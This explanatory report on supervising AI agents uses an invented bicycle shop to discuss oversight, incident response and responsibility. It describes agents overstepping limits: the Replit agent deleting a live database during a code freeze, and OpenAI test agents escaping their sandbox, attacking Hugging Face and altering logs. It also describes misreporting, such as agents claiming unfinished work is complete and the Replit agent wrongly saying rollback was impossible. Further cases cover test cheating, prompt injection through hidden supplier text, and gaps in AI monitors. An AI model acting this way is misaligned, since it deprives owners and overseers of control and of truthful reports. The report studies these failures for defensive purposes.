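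Bainbridge suggested that operators keep up their skills by controlling the process by hand for a short period in each shift. Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind similarly suggest that AI agents sometimes give people tasks the agents could do themselves, so that people can still step in when the agents fail, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind suggests AI should occasionally assign humans busywork*. This makes the system less efficient, which a business under pressure to cut costs may be reluctant to accept.

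### Checking the work afterwards

Someone who waits for the result can judge the job as a whole, at a convenient time, without slowing the agent down. However, a check at the end can only discover an irreversible action, not prevent it. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52 per cent of practitioners checked the result at the end and 69 per cent interrupted or redirected agents during the work, with many doing both.

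The volume of agents' work also makes supervision difficult. Of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues, 69 per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the code agents produce, and 51 per cent had trouble spotting problems in code that looked plausible. In addition, 41 per cent said agents often told them a job was complete when parts were missing or broken. A reviewer who reads only the agent's closing message would miss these failures, but just 20 per cent of the developers logged or audited what their agents did.

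*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), based on interviews with 17 experienced developers, describes how they reduce the work of supervising an agent. They set limits beforehand, agree a plan with the agent and divide the task into small pieces that they can test separately. One said it is better to settle the design first than to change the code later. Twelve of the 17 worked for the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

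### Letting another AI check

Developers mainly address approval fatigue by replacing the human approver with a second model. In the system Trębacz and colleagues describe, Codex works inside a sandbox and needs permission only to act outside it. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 720 would have interrupted a person for approval. The AI reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals, so a person had to deal with only three.

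The reviewer also caught 90.3 per cent of artificial test cases in which the agent went further than its user wanted. Trębacz and colleagues warn that the reviewer does not guarantee security. Testers found ways to mislead it, and it never sees what happens inside the sandbox.

Anthropic's human testers approved most of the dangerous commands in a test, while its AI check refused 89 per cent of them. Among sessions in May and June that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those with the AI check. Users chose which mode to use, so differences in their work may explain some of the gap.

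In an earlier test, Anthropic ran the AI check on 52 real actions in which Claude had overstepped. The check missed nine of them (17 per cent), though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. In the misses, it usually detected the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, it took a request to "clean up" a piece of work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic wrote that switching to the check would arguably be a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and in August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes themselves.

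A model can also review completed work and alert a person. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI ran such a monitor on tens of millions of its own coding runs over five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, which went to staff for review, and many of those came from deliberate tests. The monitor flagged every incident that employees had reported separately, as well as some they had not reported. That is encouraging, but the comparison excludes any incident that both the employees and the monitor missed.

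These systems check for dangerous actions, which most bad purchases are not. At OpenAI's ratio, the owner of the invented shop would get about one alert a month. An AI reviewer would probably stop the agent from emailing the customer list to a stranger, but it would have no reason to flag an order for 20 chains from an approved supplier unless it had information on how many the shop uses.

### Do experienced users supervise less, or differently?

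As users gain experience, they use automatic approval more often and also interrupt the agent more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when it matters. On this view, requiring people to approve every action would cause delay without necessarily making anyone safer.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, gives some support to the idea that people who delegate more can also be better at rescuing a job. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Each prompt from an expert set off about 12 actions, compared with five for a novice. When a session ran into trouble, 15 per cent of experts still reached a verified success, compared with 4 per cent of novices. But "expert" here meant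 someone who knew the subject, not someone who had used the agent for a long time, and a model estimated this expertise partly from how well the person corrected Claude.

In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review, and they used no more safeguards to make up for it. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61 per cent still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. Developers who knew of security incidents involving agents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't.

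The rise in interruptions is also weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing a request, but someone who uses automatic approval can stop it only by interrupting. Interruptions per turn can also rise while interruptions per action fall, if turns get longer. For example, a beginner who interrupts 5 per cent of turns, with five actions in each, interrupts once per 100 actions, while an experienced user who interrupts 9 per cent of turns, with 12 actions in each, interrupts only 0.75 times per 100. This calculation is only an illustration, because the turn lengths are borrowed from the figures for novices and experts.

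To settle whether experienced users supervise agents less or only differently, researchers could plant harmless imitations of trivial and serious mistakes in the work of new and experienced users, then record which ones each group caught and when. If experienced users only supervise differently, they should catch at least as many of the serious mistakes as new users, before the damage would have become permanent, while ignoring more of the trivial ones. If they supervise less, they will miss more of both. Anthropic ran a similar test with planted commands, but its published results don't separate testers by experience, and it tested people answering prompts, not people watching an agent. The change in how experienced users supervise is well documented, but nobody has yet shown that the new method protects users as well as careful approval would.

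### What the invented shop's owner should check

The owner of the invented shop has three obvious choices, with time valued at $30 an hour as before.

| What the owner checks | Time a month | Cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,000 actions, at 10 seconds each | 11 hours | $333 | Orders that are wrong as a whole although each step looks normal |
| All 200 orders, at 2 minutes each | Under 7 hours | $200 | Untrue claims in emails to suppliers, and parts the agent should have ordered but didn't |
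| The 20 most unusual orders, at 2 minutes each | 40 minutes | $20 | Mistakes that look ordinary, such as ten chains at $16 from supplier D |

Checking every action takes the most time and is probably the worst choice. The estimate of ten seconds per check is realistic, since Yan's participants took slightly less, but the owner would face about 160 prompts a day for 25 working days. By the fiftieth prompt, which the owner would reach halfway through the day's third order, Anthropic's testers were catching about one dangerous command in 20.

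Checking only unusual orders works if the wrong orders are among them. Suppose again that 1 per cent of orders, or two a month, are wrong and that the owner notices 80 per cent of the errors in the orders they review. Reviewing all 200 orders catches 1.6 errors, at $125 each. If half the wrong orders are among the 20 unusual ones, reviewing those 20 catches 0.8 errors for $20, or $25 each. If the selection is no better than chance, reviewing them catches only 0.16 errors, again at $125 each. The code that selects orders could look for sharp price rises as well as new suppliers and large orders.

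To test the selection, the owner could also check ten random ordinary orders a month, which takes another 20 minutes. Over a year, those 120 orders would almost certainly reveal a problem that affects one ordinary order in 20, but could easily miss one that affects one in 200. The owner should check unusual orders before the agent pays, but can check ordinary, returnable ones when they arrive.

Placing five orders by hand each month would take another half hour and keep the owner familiar with prices and suppliers. The whole routine comes to an hour and a half a month. Most ordinary-looking mistakes will still get through, so the agent's spending limits have to keep them small enough for the shop to afford.

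## Finding out, stopping and repairing when an agent oversteps

Some bad orders will get past the invented bicycle shop's checks, so the owner needs a plan for dealing with them. Suppose the agent is following a hidden note in supplier D's email and buying parts the shop doesn't need, up to its daily spending cap. The owner should take the following steps, roughly in order.

1. Notice the problem. The sign may be a strange parcel, a high daily total or a call from a supplier.
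2. Stop the agent by shutting down its harness. Sending it a message to stop is less reliable, because the model has to read the message and act on it.
3. Revoke its access. The owner should cancel the payment token and the mailbox login as well, since someone may have copied them, along with any tokens the agent passed to other agents.
4. Preserve the records. Someone should copy the log, the emails and the token's settings before anyone restarts the agent or tidies the mailbox.
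5. Tell the people affected. Suppliers can stop packing unwanted parts if they hear in time, and customers need to know if the agent has sent out their details.
6. Undo the damage where possible, by cancelling orders, returning parts or restoring deleted files.
7. Explain what happened, and fix the cause before restarting the agent.

The owner shouldn't wait for an explanation before stopping the agent, because it keeps spending in the meantime.

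### The cost of finding out late

Under the shop's $2,000 daily cap, the misdirected agent costs $2,000 if the owner checks its orders every morning, but $14,000 if the owner checks once a week.

The owner could also limit a week's loss to $2,000 by cutting the daily cap to about $286, but that would cover only one average order a day, and the shop places about eight. Finding out sooner is much cheaper. A check that takes a minute each working day costs $12.50 a month at $30 an hour, so it is worthwhile if it would prevent a $12,000 loss more than once in 80 years. If the shop could return most of the parts and lose only a tenth of the money, the check would have to prevent a loss more than once in eight years.

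Finding mistakes early also makes them easier to undo. A supplier can often cancel an order on the day it is placed, but a week later the mechanics may have opened the boxes and fitted some of the parts.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost control of an earlier kind of software agent, a program that followed fixed rules to send customers' orders to stock exchanges. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades. Knight eventually lost over $460 million.

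The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates stock trading, later traced the cause through the code and described this sequence in its order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013).

- In 2003 Knight stopped using a feature called Power Peg but left its code on the servers.
- In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted how much of a customer's order the program had already filled. Nobody retested Power Peg after the change.
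- In July 2012 a technician failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on Power Peg.
- On 1 August, orders with that setting started Power Peg on the eighth server. Without a working count, it kept trading after it had filled the orders.

Anyone with the code and the setting could reproduce this fault, but the code was much less help on the morning it occurred. Before the market opened, Knight's system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them. Once trading began, staff looked for the fault while the program was still running. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which started Power Peg on those servers too.

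The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for handling such an incident and that its technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. Disconnecting the program would have delayed some customers' orders, but it would have stopped the unwanted trades even while the cause was still unknown.

Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011, one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend test when the market opened on Monday, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders. According to a summary from the SEC (2013), the firm paid a $12 million penalty over the 2012 losses, without admitting or denying the findings.

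### What to keep in the record

An AI agent can make a bad purchase even when its code has no faults, so investigators have to rely on records to explain what happened. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors include the model's training, its standing instructions and the software around it. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent reads. Cognitive errors are visible failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly, though the term doesn't imply that the agent has a human-like mind.

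One incident can have causes in all three groups. In the invented shop, supplier D's note is a contextual factor, a harness that fails to filter it is a system factor, and the agent's mistaking the note for the owner's decision is a cognitive error. Separating these causes helps because a different party can fix each one. The owner can drop supplier D, the agent builder can improve the filter, and the developer can train the model to resist such notes.

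The table adapts the records that Ezell and colleagues recommend to the shop, and adds approvals.

| Record | What the invented shop's owner could find out |
|---|---|
| Instructions from the owner and the agent builder, with dates | Whether anyone had prohibited the purchase |
| Permissions in force that day | Whether the agent exceeded its limits or the owner had set them too high |
| Emails and web pages the agent read | Whether a hidden note or a wrong price was among them |
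| Tool calls, with times | What the agent ordered, and from whom |
| Results, including errors and the contents of the shopping cart | Whether a supplier's website failed or changed the order |
| Approvals, with what the screen displayed | Who accepted the order, and what they knew |
| Versions of the model, harness and tools | Whether the trouble began after an update |

The owner should keep a copy of the agent's inputs and outputs instead of relying on the developer's. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. If a customer's brakes fail six weeks after the agent ordered the wrong pads, the developer may no longer have the record.

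Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs for longer when an agent can make purchases or do other risky work. But a complete log may contain customers' addresses and private messages, so keeping everything forever creates a privacy risk. The shop could keep order records for years and delete unrelated emails much sooner.

### Why the agent's own explanation is weaker evidence

The owner can ask the agent why it bought the parts, but the answer is weak evidence because the model writes it after the purchase, as with the PocketOS agent's "confession". Knight's code is better evidence because it produced the trades.

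Many models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. This can reveal a false assumption or a plan to cheat, but Ezell and colleagues warn that it does not always match the process behind the model's actions. They also cite research in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the behaviour. Investigators can use a chain of thought as a lead, but they should check it against the tool calls.

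Even the developer may not know why a model misbehaved. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI's best explanation was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have combined to cause the problem.

One way to test an explanation is to run the agent again. The owner, or more realistically the agent builder, could switch off payments and give the same model the same instructions and emails, then repeat the test without supplier D's note. If the agent ordered the unwanted parts in 18 of 20 runs with the note but only one of 20 without it, that would be strong evidence that the note caused the purchases, whatever explanation the agent gives. The test requires a complete record of the original run and access to the same version of the model, which the developer may have withdrawn.

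### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a Replit agent that builds software from requests in ordinary language. He had declared a code freeze, meaning the agent was not to change anything. According to Fortune (2025), the agent nevertheless deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

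Lemkin then asked about recovery. In posts that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the agent told him it had destroyed every version of the database, so a rollback to an earlier state was impossible. He tried a rollback anyway and recovered his data, as Vanlightly also notes.

The agent also wrote that it had panicked. Lemkin could not check this, but he could test its claim about the rollback by trying one. Fortune reports that he thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options. According to NDTV, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the product already had backups that users could restore with one click.

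A wrong answer about whether data can be recovered can make a temporary loss permanent. People may overwrite the storage that still holds the data if they believe it is gone, or stop looking for another copy if they are wrongly told that a backup exists. It is safer to ask the company that stores the data and to restore the backup to a separate location first. Likewise, the owner of the invented shop should confirm with the supplier that an order was cancelled, even if the agent reports that it was.

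Replit offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation. It also began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. The separation matters most, because the code freeze had depended on the agent following an instruction. Lemkin told Fortune that he would now challenge an agent that made such a claim.

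### How OpenAI discovered the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested with reduced safeguards left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Fenoglio used the incident to argue that such agents are not truly autonomous. It is also an unusually well-documented example of how long an organisation can take to realise what its agents are doing.

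The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report that OpenAI published with it.

| Date in 2026 | What people knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using an unauthorised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access. |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced the activity to a test but advised that they did not need to stop it. |
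| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident, took the affected service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests. |
| 11 to 13 July | The agents compromised part of Hugging Face's systems without OpenAI's knowledge. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in but did not know which model was behind it. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. |
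| 19 July | An alert about unusual activity in its own systems led OpenAI to investigate and begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in and informed Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI publicly disclosed its involvement. |

People at OpenAI had therefore seen signs of trouble three times before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* focuses on these missed chances. The 27 June alert is the most striking, because the responders had already traced the activity to agents using the message board, yet the leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the board or understand its significance.

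On 5 July OpenAI did several things well, including preserving the evidence and revoking access. Its mistake was to resume the tests before it understood what the agents had been doing. Like Knight after its loss in 2011, OpenAI fixed the faults it had found but did not recognise the wider problem.

Hugging Face discovered the break-in before OpenAI did. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company closed the weaknesses, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, reported the incident to law enforcement and advised its users to replace their access tokens. It used language models to reconstruct the events from more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days.

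The first commercial models Hugging Face tried to use to investigate the attack blocked the work, because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to an open-weight model, which anybody can download, and ran it on its own computers. It now recommends having such a model ready before an incident. Even with a detailed log, Hugging Face could not tell whose agents had attacked it. It and the company whose agents they were made the connection only when they compared evidence from their separate investigations.

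OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI confirmed METR's figure of 700, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI also quotes some agents that found the message board but declined to join in, calling the activity unethical.

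### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI tightened the isolation of its test environments and now requires automated monitoring of its more capable models' chain of thought whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning or tests. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false. OpenAI is also clarifying who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

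On 27 June the staff let the test continue because they saw no need to stop it. The 30-minute rule instead makes pausing the default when they are unsure.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but OpenAI used lessons from the incident to improve how well its monitors detect this kind of behaviour, so they may do less well on a problem nobody has seen before.

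### Lessons for ordinary agents

OpenAI was testing these agents' hacking skills, and no user had given them a job to do. It had removed safeguards that its customers' products use, and was mostly running a research model it never intended to release. In a later test, OpenAI found that ChatGPT's usual harness and standing instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the systems around it. The owner of the invented shop therefore can't infer from this incident how often an ordering agent will overstep.

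It is more useful as evidence about how organisations respond. An outsider may notice the problem first, as Hugging Face did, so somebody has to answer the phone number given in the agent's emails. Whoever notices must also be able to act. If the owner of the invented shop is on holiday, a mechanic should be allowed to pause the agent without first proving that something is wrong, because a day's pause would delay some parts but a misdirected agent could spend another $2,000.

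The owner should also store the log where the agent can't change it. The Washington Examiner reports that some of the OpenAI agents tried to delete or alter records of their actions. Preserving the records also has a legal use, since state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to keep its internal documents.

Finally, an agent needs an acceptable way to report that it cannot do a task. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board came from those 198. A shop's agent may get an impossible job, such as finding a part that nobody makes any more. The owner can tell it to report that the part is unavailable, and should not treat that report as a failure.

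### What incident databases count

The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm and near-harm involving AI. It recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up from 233 in 2024, according to Stanford University's AI Index (cited by RockCyber). Globaia notes that the annual total was below 100 until 2022.

Few of these incidents involve an agent making a mistake in ordinary work. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) counts 109 new entries from February to April 2026. The largest group, with 22 entries, was scams using fake or manipulated media. Only seven entries were failures of agents or similar software at work. Besides the PocketOS deletion, these seven include an agent that allegedly deleted 15 years of family photos while organising a computer desktop, and another that reportedly erased a whole drive while trying to clear a project's temporary files.

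The true number is certainly higher. Atherton says the database covers only a fraction of what happens because it depends on public reports. People are unlikely to report minor mistakes, such as 20 unwanted bicycle chains. Companies often have no duty to disclose incidents, and Platformer points out that OpenAI was not required to reveal as much as it did about the Hugging Face incident. Some failures also go unnoticed, as when an agent sells something too cheaply. The study of agents damaging files found 290 reports of that problem alone, although its sources and dates differ from the database's.

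The total could be rising even if AI isn't becoming less reliable, because people use more AI each year, journalists write more about it, and the database's editors add older cases they had missed. To calculate a failure rate, the editors would also need to know how many jobs agents completed without trouble.

The entries often lack the detail needed to judge an incident. In MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts rated the severity of harm in ten incidents. Their agreement scored only 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, probably in part because the reports were incomplete. The database includes the Replit deletion through press coverage such as The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025), but a news story can't replace the agent's full log.

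An owner can still use the databases to find failures worth planning for, such as a deletion that also destroys the backups. The invented shop's own records are a better source for an error rate. After six months they would cover 1,200 orders, and the random checks would let the owner estimate how many were wrong.

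## Deciding who is morally responsible

The invented bicycle shop's records can show what its agent bought, but not who is morally responsible for the purchase. Suppose the shop has promised a customer new brakes in time for a race. Supplier D emails a price list with hidden text falsely telling automated buyers that the shop's owner has confirmed that D's brake pads fit. The agent buys 20 pairs for $240. The pads don't fit, D refuses to take them back, and the customer misses the race and loses a $90 entry fee.

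### What "responsible" can mean

Several people and things caused this harm, in the sense that it wouldn't have happened without them. They include the writer of the hidden text, the agent, the owner who put the agent to work and the courier who delivered the pads. Nobody would blame the courier, because blaming someone requires that they did wrong and could have acted otherwise.

Someone who is not to blame can still have a duty to explain or to pay. The customer dealt with the shop, so the owner owes the customer an account of what went wrong, even if the owner took every sensible precaution. An insurer may refund the entry fee although it had nothing to do with the brake pads. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people often confuse responsibility with liability, and focusing on who has to pay leaves out the duty to answer for what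 happened.

### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) makes the best-known argument that nobody may be to blame for a machine's mistake. It starts with ordinary machines, where the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. A person whose candle burns down the house is responsible for the fire, because everyone knows what a candle does. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because no user could have expected that.

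A machine that learns has no such manual. One of Matthias's examples is an office lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in the building. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and the missed meeting costs the company a lot of money. The manufacturer can reply that the lift has changed its own settings since delivery, so nobody could have predicted or prevented the delay.

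1. It is just to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it and knew enough to choose differently.
2. Nobody has enough control over a learning machine, or can predict it well enough, to meet that condition for everything it does.
3. So for some of what it does, it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias thought society could close this gap by giving up such machines, but would not want to because simpler programs can't do the same work.

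### Control and foresight in the two kinds of agent

As Matthias himself says, the claim about control fails for a rule-based program. The programmer can inspect every line, so any error is the programmer's. In the invented example, the shop's old program could buy the wrong part only if someone had written that part into its rule.

The Knight Capital losses show that, even for rule-based software, the condition about knowledge must cover what people could reasonably have found out as well as what they actually knew. Nobody at Knight knew that the old trading code would start up again, yet few people would conclude that nobody was responsible, because staff could have retested the code or read the 97 warning emails.

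An AI agent fits Matthias's description better. Its model is a neural network, and as he points out, nobody can read such a network's knowledge directly. People can only infer it from how the network behaves in tests. But his hardest case is a machine that keeps learning while it works, whereas the model in an ordering agent normally stays the same between jobs and only the text it reads changes. The developer can test the same model thousands of times before release, and the agent builder can re-run a bad order afterwards.

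People can also control an AI agent without predicting what it will do. The shop's owner can't foresee which order will go wrong but can cap the price of every order. The owner can also foresee that some orders, perhaps 1 per cent, will go wrong.

Statistical knowledge is enough to make someone responsible for an unreasonable risk. Matthias dismisses such knowledge in a footnote, arguing that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run close to their best performance guarantees nothing about a particular lift, so it doesn't help to decide who is responsible. But we blame a driver who speeds past a school for taking the risk, even though the driver doesn't know whether a child will step into the road.

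Matthias has a point that nobody may be responsible for an accident when the risk was reasonable and everyone took proper care. But such accidents happened before learning machines existed. He gives the example of a technician who steers a vehicle on Mars by remote control and loses it in a sandstorm because signals take 20 minutes to arrive. He says that nobody is responsible and that society bears the loss. AI agents may make such accidents more common, but that is a smaller claim than the one he is usually remembered for.

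### Many hands

It can also be hard to hold anyone responsible when many people contributed to a harm. In her 1996 essay "Accountability in a Computerized Society", Helen Nissenbaum called this the problem of many hands. It was one of four barriers to accountability she described, along with software bugs, the habit of blaming the computer, and companies that own software without accepting liability for it.

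Her example is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine of the 1980s, whose story Elish (2019) retells in *Moral Crumple Zones*. If a technician typed certain commands quickly, the machine delivered radiation but displayed an error, so the technician would give the dose again. Six known accidents involved massive overdoses. So many programmers, managers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to identify the individuals most responsible.

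The Therac-25 ran ordinary code, so the problem is not unique to AI agents, but they do add a new kind of contributor. Supplier D contributed to the shop's order while the agent was placing it, whereas everyone who shaped the Therac-25's software did so before a patient's treatment began.

If five people each skip a safety check, the number of people involved doesn't by itself make any of them less responsible for the check they skipped. The main problem is that each can blame the other four, and an outsider can't tell who was supposed to do what. A written division of duties between the shop and the agent builder would solve much of this and take an afternoon to write.

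### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, they can all escape blame, but one person can also be given too much of it. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who absorbs the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

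In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The operators had shut off pumps that were cooling it, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct display of the water level in the steam generator tank, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and they misjudged the level. For weeks, managers had also tolerated the clogging that set off the accident.

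Elish finds the same pattern in the crash of Air France Flight 447, which killed 228 people in 2009. Ice blocked the sensors that measure airspeed, and the autopilot returned control to the pilots, who responded wrongly. American news reports concentrated on the pilots, although Airbus already knew that these sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them on other aircraft. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, attention soon turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian and that the car's own automatic braking was off.

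Elish doesn't deny that the people in these cases made mistakes, but she argues that they received a disproportionate share of the blame. Her evidence is a small set of famous accidents and their press coverage, so it can't show how often the wrong person is blamed. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, where the press blamed the computer, partly because investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the story came out.

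AI agents create many jobs like the safety driver's. Suppose the invented shop's owner tells a mechanic to approve the agent's orders, but the screen shows only "Submit order form?" The mechanic clicks "yes" on the brake pad order. The log now shows a human approval, so the owner may be tempted to stop looking for other causes. Medsker and Virmani, writing on AIhub, add that the same people do unnoticed work before anything fails. If the mechanic quietly corrects three bad orders a week, the agent gets credit for being reliable.

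### Replies to Matthias

One reply is that people are responsible for the act of handing over a job. An employer can't predict everything an employee will do, but chose the employee, the job and the amount of supervision. A dog owner can't predict whom the dog will bite, but knows that dogs bite and holds the lead. An AI agent can do a range of work as an employee can, but like a dog it can't share the blame, so all of it stays with people.

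This reply addresses the claim that nobody has enough control. The shop's owner controlled whether to use an agent and how much it could spend, though not which brake pads it chose. Matthias partly concedes the point. He says a lift manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings, but calls that a different matter and adds that there may have been no safer kind to sell. The shop did have a safer option, because its old program would never have read supplier D's email.

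Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace the choices back further. They argue that when an agent deletes a company's live data, people designed its training, set its permissions and authorised its use. Calling the agent "autonomous" draws attention away from those decisions. That is right, but a failure can follow from human decisions without any of them being wrong. An owner who chose a well-tested agent and gave it tight limits may have done nothing wrong, so the argument narrows the gap without closing it.

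Another reply is that the gap is in the evidence, because somebody is responsible but nobody can show who. Hugging Face at first couldn't tell whose agents had broken in, and Scott Shambaugh still doesn't know who ran the agent that attacked him. In both cases, somebody had deployed the agents. Better logs and identities for agents would help in cases like these.

Identifiers and logs would not help with the lift, because everyone knows its manufacturer and its log might already be complete. Records answer Matthias's argument only on foresight, and only over time. A record of one failure makes later failures of the same kind foreseeable, so only the first can be excused on the grounds that nobody could have known.

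In a third reply, Fenoglio argues that accountability doesn't pass to the machine, because it depends on social standing, not ability. This doesn't contradict Matthias's premises, since he never claimed that the machine was responsible. It does rule out a conclusion others might draw from his argument, that the agent must be to blame if no person is. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system that standing.

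### Can an owner manage an agent like an employee?

The comparison with an employer suggests that the usual ways of managing people might also work on AI agents. Economists study the difficulty of managing people as the principal-agent problem. A principal hires an agent who knows more about the work and may want different things, and it costs money to find out what the agent is doing.

Suppose the invented shop employed a human buyer on a fixed wage. Comparing prices carefully would save the shop $200 a month, but it is tedious, and the buyer would do it only for an extra $50. The owner can't see how carefully the buyer compares prices, so the buyer has a reason not to bother. A bonus of 30 per cent of the savings fixes this, because the buyer gets $60, which is more than the $50 needed, and the shop keeps $140. Any share above 25 per cent would be enough.

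Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds that the familiar problems of delegating to human agents also arise with AI agents, but that the solutions carry over less well. An owner knows little about an agent's abilities before using it and may not be able to judge its work afterwards. Instructions leave room for interpretation, and an agent may pass work on to other agents that the owner has never heard of.

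The bonus wouldn't motivate an AI agent, though, because it has no use for $60. A builder could try to make the agent value its own money, but then it would have a reason to put its own interests ahead of the shop's, which is the conflict the bonus was supposed to remove. Fines fail for the same reason. An agent that valued its freedom might respond to the threat of losing it, but it would also have a reason to resist being switched off. Loss of reputation doesn't hurt an agent that doesn't care what people think. Monitoring still works in principle, but Kolt expects it to be expensive when agents act faster than people can follow.

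Kolt also argues that these remedies often address the wrong fault, because human agents tend to cause harm through disloyalty, whereas AI agents tend to cause it through incompetence in an unfamiliar situation, as when a customer service agent misstates company policy. This was a fair description in January 2025, but it is less accurate now. When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests, it pursued a good result in a way that the testers didn't want. That looks much more like a problem of motivation than of skill, whether or not the model has motives in the human sense.

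Pay, reputation and punishment still influence the companies behind the agent. A developer can lose customers, and a builder can lose a contract. But these companies also have their own interests. If the builder of the shop's agent took a commission from supplier D, the owner would face the old problem of divided loyalty, with the builder acting through the agent.

### Responsibility as a set of promises

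*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (Burgess, 2026) divides responsibility among the components of the system. It applies Promise Theory, which Burgess first developed to describe software that manages computers. In this theory, a promise is any signal of what a component will do. For example, the shape of a door handle counts as a promise that it will open the door. The theory's basic rule is that nothing can make a promise on behalf of anything else.

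This implies what Burgess calls the Downstream Principle, that whoever receives something is responsible for accepting it. The model is responsible for how it responds to a prompt, and the harness is responsible for acting on the response, since it could have refused. A tool is responsible for granting access. The owner has final responsibility for the agent.

This is useful for finding missing checks. In the brake pad order, it highlights each point where something accepted a claim it could have rejected. The supplier claimed by email that the owner had approved the pads, but under the basic rule the supplier had no power to give that assurance. The harness could have checked the owner's own messages for the approval.

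Burgess's view is much less convincing as an account of blame. He writes that if tools lie about their results, the agent is responsible for rejecting them. The same rule applied to people would make the victim of a lie responsible for believing it. It also pushes responsibility towards the last person in the chain, who often knows least, and so risks creating another moral crumple zone. Burgess does allow that negligence by any party could shift the balance of responsibility. He also imagines that the law might one day treat an AI agent like a minor, and later as a responsible individual, though under Fenoglio's argument ability alone would not justify that step.

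### Whom people blame in experiments

Customers, colleagues and juries will assign blame whether or not philosophers agree on who deserves it. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people might do this. British and American participants read a story in which an AI system hacks bank accounts, then rated each party's blame from 0 to 100. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total.

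| What happens in the story | Blame for the person | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The person tells the AI to make money by hacking | 87 | 47 |
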